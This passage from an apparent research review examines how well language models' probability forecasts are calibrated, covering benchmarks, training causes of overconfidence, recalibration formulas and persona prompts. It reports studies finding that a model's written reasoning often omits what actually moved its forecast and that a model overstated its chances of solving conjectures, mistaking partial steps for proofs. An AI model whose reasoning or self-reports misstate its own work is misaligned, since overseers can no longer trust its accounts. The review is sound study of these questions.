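The model with the fewest mismatches has the lowest ECE and the model with the most has the highest, so the misreading probably accounts for much of the spread in published ECE. The last three columns avoid this problem by using the model's confidence in the answer it rated more likely, which is 90% whether it wrote 10 or 90. By this measure, GPT-5.2 is overconfident by about 15 points instead of 40, and Qwen3 is slightly worse.

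All five models are still overconfident, and the three that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning still have the largest gaps. The claim about reasoning may therefore be partly right. But the models differ in many other ways, and Nel did not test any of them with its reasoning turned off.

Nel also reports that when the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 27% of the time, whereas a calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10%. The error rates for individual models range from 15% to 32% and average 25%. They depend on whether the yes-or-no answer was correct, so the misreading does not distort them. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 30% of the answers it gave with over 70% confidence and 28% of those it gave with over 90%, so its answers were only slightly more reliable at the higher threshold.

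Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its numbers can be read as probabilities of yes. The table below merges some of Nel's bins to reduce noise.

| Claude's stated probability | Average | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 5% | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| 10–20% | 15% | 6 of 32 | 19% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 25 of 73 | 34% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 24 of 70 | 34% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 34 of 53 | 64% |
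| 80–90% | 85% | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Over 90% | 95% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

When Claude said about 70%, the event happened 64% of the time, a gap that chance could easily explain. The 64% is itself noisy, since events Claude put in the 60s happened 72% of the time and those it put in the 70s happened 54% of the time. The errors were larger elsewhere. Events Claude put above 90% happened 70% of the time, not much more often than those it put at about 70%, and events it considered very unlikely happened about one time in five.

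### A larger test on Polymarket

KalshiBench also seemed to show that most models forecast worse than always guessing the base rate. Only Claude did better, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240 for the base rate. But the other models' numbers were misread, which inflated their Brier scores too, so this result is unreliable for them.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a similar test with ten times as many questions. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without search or market prices, and asked only for a probability. About half of the questions resolved after June 2025. On these, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The smaller Qwen model did worse than the base rate, and the larger one was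 indistinguishable from it. The comparison slightly favors the base rate, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

They also split Claude Opus's Brier score into its parts. On the later questions, the calibration penalty was 0.012 and discrimination was 0.034. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points.

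The same calculation on Nel's table for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a calibration penalty of about 0.020 and discrimination of 0.034. Small bins inflate both terms, and with only 300 questions, chance alone would add roughly 0.007 to each. After allowing for that, the calibration penalties in the two studies are almost the same. Their headlines differ because Nel emphasizes errors that a user would notice, while Li and colleagues ask whether the forecasts beat a simple baseline, which a model can do even when it is ten points off on average.

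Newer models did not do better in this test. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant difference. Li and colleagues describe their later questions as beyond the training data of all four Claude models, but their table of cutoff dates shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6's data runs to January 2026, after 480 of its later questions had resolved. The corresponding number for the two Opus models is only 51 out of about 1,500, so their scores are less likely to reflect answers in the training data.

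### FOReCAst and agreement with the crowd

A benchmark can also define calibration as agreement with human forecasters. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions. Of these, 1,758 had yes-or-no answers, and the rest asked for a date or a quantity. They tested 13 models without search, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, all small and old even in 2025. They measured confidence from token probabilities because most of the models could not reliably write down a number when asked.

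Yuan and colleagues call their measure a modified Brier score. It replaces the outcome with a "gold confidence", which they calculate from P, the probability that the Metaculus crowd gave to the actual outcome just before the question resolved:

Gold confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−log₂(P / 0.5)))

Gold confidence is 0.5 if the crowd gave the actual outcome 50%, and only 0.73 if the crowd gave it 100%. A model that correctly gave an outcome 100% would therefore lose points for going above 73%. This score doesn't measure whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time.

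The published scores also seem inconsistent with the formula. OLMo-7B scored 0.82, where 0 is best. Whenever the crowd favored the actual outcome, gold confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.73, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.53. For the average to reach 0.82, the crowd would have had to favor the wrong outcome on more than 60% of the questions just before they resolved, which is very unlikely. The benchmark's main finding, that accuracy and calibration did not go together, may be correct, but these scores support it only weakly.

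### Differences between subjects

A model with good calibration overall may still be unreliable on a particular subject. Karkar and Chopra found that accuracy varied widely across six subject areas. Without news articles, the four models averaged 85% correct on geopolitics and 47% on finance. The confusion that affected the Brier scores does not affect these figures, because accuracy does not depend on the confidence number. But each area had only 25 questions, and all four models answered the same ones, so a few unusual questions could shift every model's result in the same direction.

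The larger Polymarket test suggests that such differences do not carry over from one model to another. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had its best Brier score for any subject (0.102) and Claude Opus 4.6 had its worst (0.229). Li and colleagues conclude that no subject is easy for language models in general. Thirty-four questions are also too few to show which subjects suit which model.

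Karkar and Chopra also claim that forecasts depend on how the question is asked. The only change they tested was adding up to ten news snippets that predated the question. With the snippets, average accuracy across all models and subjects fell from 63.7% to 62.2%. It rose by 12 points on finance and fell by 14 points on entertainment.

Their examples show how news can move a model from a right answer to a wrong one. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.65, but the tariffs never reached that level. Another question asked whether applications to MATS, a research training program, would open in March. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show,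 which has the same initials. The model switched from a correct "yes" to "no" because registration for the show opens earlier.

### Hard and easy questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan before they collected the data.

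Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered six sets of questions, none of which involved forecasting events. For multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the probability of the option it favored. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

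This comparison has a weakness, because the sets differ in more than difficulty and the researchers compared them only after seeing the results. Sorting questions by how often a model got them right can also create the effect artificially, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on the questions it happened to get wrong.

Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set in advance. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers used US government life tables to calculate the actual probability that each guess would be that close. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the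 actual probability was 92.0%.

The simplest explanation is that a model's confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on hard questions and a 90% chance on easy ones, and its confidence moves only half as far from 50% as it should. Its estimates will be 30% and 70%, so it will be overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones, even without a general bias toward overconfidence.

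Models varied greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. ECE on LifeEval averaged 0.037 for the five models with built-in reasoning, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. At the extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. These results count against the view that reasoning always harms calibration, although life expectancy is an unusually favorable subject. The models may have seen the life tables in training, and the size of the margin makes the difficulty obvious.

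If the effect carries over to forecasting, the models' overconfidence on KalshiBench is to be expected, since they were right on only about two-thirds of the questions. The same models might be underconfident on questions that are nearly settled, such as whether a candidate far ahead in the polls will win. Saying simply that a model is overconfident by ten points would then be misleading, because the error would depend on the mix of questions.

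### Predicting one's own success

The largest calibration error in this literature comes from a model's estimates of its own ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that applies differential equations to curved shapes. The model had to choose problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to state a probability for each. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with access to the web and calculation software. The researchers verified the solutions with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

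The researchers excluded 13 problems that someone had already solved, that their own wording had made too easy, or that did not state a clear claim. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% every time. It solved three of the 17 problems for which it estimated a 70% to 79% chance of success.

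The estimates still helped rank the problems. The model solved 3 of the 8 problems it put in the 80s, but only 3 of the 61 it put below 70%. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. This figure is imprecise because it rests on nine solved problems, and a rough 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.91. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because one argument settled two related problems and another settled three.

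The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If a model screens many conjectures and its estimates contain random errors, the ones that pass a 50% threshold will disproportionately be those it overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average across all the conjectures. The instruction to find 100 problems also encouraged overestimates. If the model could find only 30 that it would probably solve, it could complete the list only by raising its estimates for the rest, and it rated 42 of the 87 between 50% and 59%. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it would have performed on problems it rated lower.

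Predicting one's own success differs from predicting world events because the forecaster needs to know its own abilities, and the result depends on how long it works and with which tools. A person forecasting an election can consult polls, past elections and market prices, but no comparable record exists of how often a new model settles open conjectures. The model had to judge by how promising an approach looked, and Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. Its overconfidence on this task does not imply that it would be equally overconfident about interest rates.

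People make similar mistakes about their own performance. In an experiment reported in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants estimated their chances of passing successive levels of a task. They were underconfident about the first level, which 87% passed, and overconfident about the harder ones. Those who passed the first level and chose to continue remained too optimistic.

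### How this fits with near-superforecaster accuracy

Most of these calibration studies tested bare models, not the systems that the Forecasting Research Institute found to be statistically tied with superforecasters. Adding search makes a large difference. According to accelxr, the system in *AIA Forecaster* had a Brier score of 0.361 on live markets without search and 0.100 with it. The score without search is much worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get, which is possible only if many confident forecasts were wrong.

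*CHAIN* (2026) directly compares a forecasting system with a model answering on its own. The system had a lower calibration penalty (0.014 versus 0.045), higher discrimination (0.047 versus 0.028) and a lower Brier score (0.202 versus 0.253). With forecasts grouped into ten bins, the largest gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 23 percentage points for the system and 39 for the model alone. That is a big improvement, but a user who relied on forecasts from the system's worst bin would still be badly misled.

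Seeing market prices also improves models' calibration. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants see a recent price, and a model that repeats it is as well calibrated as the market. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested the effect of prices on markets about whether particular words would come up in company earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market's probability as a starting point to evaluate, and the improvement was greatest where the market was uncertain. Good calibration on such forecasts does not show that a model could produce calibrated probabilities without the price.

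Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. If the hard-easy effect applies, forecasters should be less overconfident, or even underconfident, on the many ForecastBench market questions with prices near 0 or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* does extremize its system's forecasts, pushing them away from 50%, which would be the wrong correction for an overconfident forecaster. Averaging several forecasts can also make extremizing necessary, because it pulls the result towards the middle.

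Calibration errors of the size found in these studies affect the Brier score only modestly. Removing Claude Opus's calibration error in the Polymarket study would have improved its score from about 0.193 to 0.181. Most of its remaining error came from not knowing which events would happen, and search helps with that. A system can therefore approach superforecasters' accuracy mainly by becoming better informed, even if its probabilities are still several points off.

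### Forecasts below 5% and above 95%

We found no public calibration curve for a 2026 forecasting system that separates out forecasts below 5% or above 95%, although one may exist. *CHAIN* reports its largest calibration gap but not where on the probability scale it occurs. The best available evidence comes from the bare models tested in KalshiBench.

The confusion described above probably doesn't affect low numbers in KalshiBench much, because a model that answers "no" and writes 4 is very unlikely to mean that it is 4% sure of its answer. When the models gave events less than a 10% chance, their forecasts averaged between 4% and 5%, but the events happened more often than that. They happened in 2 of 10 cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, 7 of 36 for Claude Opus 4.5, 10 of 38 for Kimi-K2 and 26 of 73 for Qwen3. GPT-5.2 made only one such forecast. For Claude, the 95% interval around the observed frequency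 is about 10% to 35%, so even the lower end is nearly twice the average forecast. However, the models answered the same questions, so the same unexpected outcomes may explain errors by several models.

Of the 20 events that Claude put above 90%, 14 happened. That is 70%, with an interval from about 48% to 85%. The figures for the other four models are hard to interpret, because many of their high numbers came with the answer "no".

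Nel does not divide the lowest group further, so these results do not show whether a stated 1% is more or less reliable than a stated 8%. Rounding limits what a finer division could show. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%. A model that rounds this way cannot state 2%, only 0% or 5%.

Checking very low probabilities also takes many resolved questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and is perfectly calibrated, the chance that none of them happens is 37%. If the true rate is 3%, that chance is still 5%. Ruling out a true rate of 2% or more at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 149 such forecasts with no events.

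Errors in this range can be hard to see in summary statistics. Suppose a system gives a probability of 1% in a tenth of its forecasts, and 5% of those events happen. The system has underestimated these risks by a factor of five, but this adds only 0.004 to its ECE.

Backtests could supply enough questions, but leaked answers make them especially unreliable for forecasts near 0% and 100%. A system that finds the answer in a leaked article will give a probability close to 0% or 100% and almost always be right. Its most confident forecasts would then look much better calibrated than they would be on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

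## Why are the estimates miscalibrated, and what corrects them?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and they grade each prediction with the log score. Because that score is strictly proper, the resulting base model should be fairly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model's favored answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it 70%. Lowering those probabilities to 60% would improve the score, and a long training run should already have made such an easy improvement. Developers then train the model for goals other than the log score, and most explanations of overconfidence start with this later training.

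### Training on human approval

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers and then on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give more of the answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure doesn't reward the chatbot for giving probabilities that match how often events happen.

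OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that this later training harms calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the base model's token probabilities closely matched its share of correct answers, but after the later training they no longer did. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported a similar decline for Llama-70B. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that stated confidence also rose after such training, with most ratings moving to the top of a scale from 0 to 10.

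*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models. Average ECE on MMLU was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 after the later training. Adding the chat format, which marks the turns of a conversation, raised it to 0.220. Accuracy improved at both steps.

These comparisons combine several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues separated them by comparing three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The version trained only to imitate example answers, a method that also uses the log score, stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that also had preference training was badly miscalibrated.

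None of these experiments used forecasting questions, and most measured token probabilities or the agreement between repeated samples. Forecasting studies mostly use stated probabilities, which were poorly calibrated even before preference training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage, ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat versions. Preference training therefore seems to worsen an existing problem. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people express certainty.

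Rewards for correct answers, which developers use to improve reasoning, can also cause overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one measures only accuracy. If an event has a 60% chance and the model answers "yes" with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when p is 100%.

### Greater confidence in its own answers

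Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer because it appears as their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was 0.18 higher. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 points and 0.087.

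The multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the damage to calibration. The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn as if it were the model's answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model had not chosen most of them. When most answers are wrong, anything that raises confidence in all of them makes calibration worse. But the effect also appeared on three sets of open-ended questions, where stated confidence rose by 8 to 17 points on average.

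The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's suggestion before asking for a confidence. This is easy to do but only reduces the problem. The confidences for the four options, which should add up to 100%, still totaled between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

The remedy might help on a test like KalshiBench, where models answered yes or no before giving a number. It helps less when models give the probability of an event directly, because they have no earlier answer to rate.

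### Reasoning that doesn't match the forecast

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its forecast. The model tested was Eternis-Forecaster, which was trained for forecasting. It reads news articles in the prompt, gives a short answer, and states its confidence that the answer is right.

The researchers removed one article at a time. In 460 cases this changed the model's stated confidence by more than five points, but in 107 of them (23%) its written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. This suggests that the written reasoning often omits what influenced the forecast. The true share may be lower than 23%, because each figure averaged only three runs and some of the changes in confidence could be chance. Omission was much rarer when the researchers inserted a misleading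 article. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

They also had a larger version of the model answer immediately, without reasoning. It gave the same answer as it did with reasoning on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Since this model's confidence is nearly the same without written reasoning, the reasoning is unlikely to be the main source of its overconfidence.

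Reasoning affects token probabilities more. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, had models write a rationale and then measured the probabilities they assigned to "Yes" and "No". For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, these token probabilities had an ECE of 0.230, compared with 0.111 for stated probabilities. By the time the model reaches "Yes" or "No", its rationale usually favors one of them strongly. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence instead when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so the share of samples that agreed understated its accuracy.

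### Training with a proper score as the reward

If the wrong reward causes overconfidence, a proper score is an obvious replacement. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions with news headlines, rewarding each forecast with its negative Brier score. A second experiment added 100,000 software-generated questions.

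On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215 and an ECE of 0.089. Training on the 10,000 questions improved these to 0.199 and 0.067. Adding the extra questions and averaging seven forecasts lowered them further, to 0.190 and 0.062. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 and 0.043.

A proper score does not guarantee good calibration if the training algorithm distorts the score. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division removes information about how large the errors were.

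Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model's two answers are 90% and 100%. The 100% answer scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so 90% is better on average, as a proper score ensures. But dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the gain and the loss equally large. The 100% answer then gains nine times for every time it loses, and training pushes the model towards 100%. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts from a model trained this way were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. When they left out the division, the share was 7.9%.

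Training a model on open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, requires a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, devised by Damani and colleagues, that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance s of being right, stating that chance earns s − s(1 − s) = s² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true chance of being right.

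The log penalty would not work here. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an honest attempt, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

For yes-or-no questions, the choice of proper score seems to matter less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested the Brier score, the log score and three others as rewards, and all five improved both the Brier score and ECE. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the log score gave the lowest ECE. Training also moved many forecasts to low probabilities, so part of the improvement may come from learning that most events in such questions don't happen.

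Very rare events are an exception. Because the log penalty has no upper limit, developers may cap it by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the capped score is no longer proper, because a forecaster who believes an event has a chance below 0.1% gets a better expected score by reporting zero. The same calculation shows that this holds for beliefs up to about 0.27%. Training with this cap would therefore reward a model for reporting zero when it believes an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

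### Reading confidence from the model's activations

Sarfati and colleagues tried to assess a model's answers without relying on its stated confidence. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to estimate whether its answer will prove correct. This leaves the model unchanged.

On 3,020 answers from Eternis-Forecaster, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. But the probe and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each. In this model, the probe's estimates seem to carry much the same information as stated confidence but are better calibrated.

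The comparison gave the probe an advantage, because the researchers trained it on outcomes but did not correct the stated confidence. They made a fairer comparison on mathematics problems, using a model already trained for calibration. After recalibration, that model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

Probes helped more on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for the first and from 0.255 to 0.102 for the second, and AUROC rose by about 0.1 for both. Excluding cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability left a statistically clear AUROC gain only for GLM-4.5-Air. That remaining gain is the best evidence here that a model's activations can contain information missing from its stated confidence. The method requires access to the activations, which most users of closed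 models don't have.

### Averaging repeated forecasts

Users of any model can ask the same question several times and average the answers. The average's Brier score (lower is better) is never worse than the mean score of the individual answers, and it is lower by exactly the variance of those answers. For example, if two runs give 60% and 90%, their average is 75%, and its Brier score is 0.0225 lower than the mean of the two runs' scores, whether or not the event happens.

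In tests by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, but its ECE was still 0.097, down from 0.111. Averaging three forecasts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.143. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct an error they share. If every run gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, the average will also be 90%.

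### Recalibration after the fact

Recalibration can correct such shared errors. A common formula works with the logit of a probability, the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. The constant a shifts all forecasts up or down. A value of b below 1 moves them closer together, and towards 50% if a = 0. Researchers choose the a and b that would have given the best log score on past forecasts.

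With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A 95% forecast has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. A 2% forecast has odds of 1 to 49, which become 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

Dai and colleagues tested a closely related method, Platt scaling, which in their version uses p instead of logit(p) on the right-hand side. They also tested isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Neither method can change the order of the forecasts (isotonic regression can only create ties), so neither can improve discrimination much.

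The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a language model with one billion parameters. It takes both the question and the original forecast as input, so it can correct two forecasts of 80% differently. It outputs a distribution over possible values of the event's probability, built from Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β), which serves as the corrected forecast.

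Training the calibrator on outcomes alone cannot determine how wide this distribution should be. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), for example, get the same log score whatever the outcome, because both have a mean of 60%, even though the second is much narrower. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions they used the spread of users' forecasts, and for Polymarket questions the movement of the price over time. The resulting width predicted the size of forecasting errors better than the models' stated confidence did.

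The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Human forecasts contributed little to this improvement. The calibrator still reached a Brier score of 0.128 and an ECE of 0.036 when trained on outcomes alone. Platt scaling, which has only two parameters, reached 0.129 and 0.034.

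The methods differed more on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform that none of the corrections had been fitted to. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. It includes *Future-as-Label* (2026), a later project by Turtel and others that trained the same model with the log score as its reward.

| Method | Brier score, main test | ECE, main test | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
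| Stated probability | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On the main test, isotonic regression did as well as retraining the whole model. The comparison is uneven, because the simple corrections were fitted to questions from the same platforms as the test, while the retrained model in *Future-as-Label* learned from questions based on news articles. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a comparison with the same data, model and computing budget.

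Both simple corrections made the forecasts worse on Kalshi, probably because the base rate there was different. On the main test, the recalibrated forecasts favored the correct outcome about 83% of the time despite weak discrimination, which suggests that roughly five in six events did not happen. On Kalshi, they favored the correct outcome only about 60% of the time. A correction fitted to mostly "no" outcomes would have lowered many of the Kalshi forecasts too far.

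### Applying the correction to a 2% catastrophe estimate

The correction with b = 0.5 is plausible for ordinary questions. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts below 10% in KalshiBench averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened. The correction turns 5% into 18.7%.

If the same model then gives a catastrophe a 2% chance, the formula raises the estimate to 12.5%, about six times as high. It would raise an estimate of 0.1% about thirtyfold, to 3.1%. The correction comes from questions about everyday events, not catastrophes, and mostly from forecasts well above 2%.

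Other formulas would fit those questions about as well. One is logit(p′) = −1.06 + 2.12p, which uses p instead of logit(p), as Dai and colleagues did. Its results stay within 1.5 percentage points of the first formula's for estimates between 20% and 80%, but it turns 2% into 27%, while the first formula turns 2% into 12.5%. Even thousands of ordinary forecasts in that middle range could not show whether 2%, 12.5% or 27% is closest to the truth.

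### When extremizing is right

Extremizing uses the same formula with b above 1. It corrects forecasts that are too cautious, as averages often are when they combine estimates from people or models with different information.

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favors the event by 4 to 1. Each says 80%, so their average is also 80%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the two ratios to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Setting b = 2 gives the same answer. If both forecasters had found the same evidence, 80% would already be right and extremizing would make it worse. Repeated runs of one model on the same articles are closer to this second case.

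The right correction also depends on the base rate the forecasters started from. Suppose the two forecasters start from a base rate of 1%, and separate evidence leads each of them to 2%. Together, the evidence supports about 4%. Extremizing away from 50% with b = 2 would lower the estimate to 0.04%, about a hundredth of the correct figure. The formula gives the right answer only if a is about 4.6, which makes it push forecasts away from 1% rather than 50%. Correcting a forecast of a rare event this way therefore requires knowing which base rate the forecasters started from and how much of their evidence they shared.

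## Does asking the model to answer as a superforecaster or expert change its estimates?

Recalibration adjusts a probability after the model has stated it. Many users instead try to get a better probability from the model by adding a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a superforecaster or a virologist. The prompt might change an estimate from, say, 30% to 20%, but only outcomes can show whether 20% is more accurate. Users may also ask the same question under many personas, hoping to get a spread of answers they can use in place of a panel of people.

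Personas have changed some estimates, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Two studies found no measurable benefit, while a third found that forecasts became less accurate without personas. In a test with more than 2,000 personas, the answers varied far less than those of human experts. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from ordinary questions and from models released in 2024.

### A superforecaster persona on ordinary questions

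Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared a plain request for a forecast with 37 variations on it. They gave all 38 prompts to four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended.

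One prompt variation described the model as "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions". The table compares it with the plain request and some of the other prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
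| Short superforecaster persona | 45.3% | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Take a deep breath | 44.7% | 14.6 points | −0.005 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

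The persona made forecasts bolder but not measurably more accurate. The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so a change of 0.001 is negligible. The 95% interval runs from an improvement of about 0.012 to a deterioration of about 0.009, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

Forecasts can change without affecting the expected Brier score if they move from one side of the true probability to an equal distance on the other. On average, the persona moved forecasts from about 63% to 67% for the outcome the model favored. If such outcomes happen 65% of the time, both forecasts are off by two points and get the same expected score. Schoenegger and colleagues did not measure calibration separately, so the persona may have changed it.

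The persona itself is a more likely cause of the shift than the wording around it. The persona prompt told the model to "then provide" a probability, which might have encouraged it to write something else first and so contributed to the shift. But the prompt about taking a deep breath used the same words and moved forecasts much less.

The two prompts about base rates did slightly better than the persona. Their benefit was statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that treated four models' answers to the same question as independent. In the main analysis, which accounted for the dependence between those answers, no prompt significantly improved accuracy.

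The published p-values for the main analysis are probably too high because the table seems to correct for multiple comparisons twice. Correcting once gives 0.13 instead of 0.77 for the better base-rate prompt, and 0.93 instead of 0.997 for the persona. Neither result becomes significant, but the evidence for base-rate prompts is less weak than the published p-value suggests.

The Bayesian prompt asked the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. This produced the boldest forecasts and significantly reduced accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. For example, a model that counts two overlapping pieces of news as separate evidence will move its forecast too far.

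### Longer personas and reasoning models

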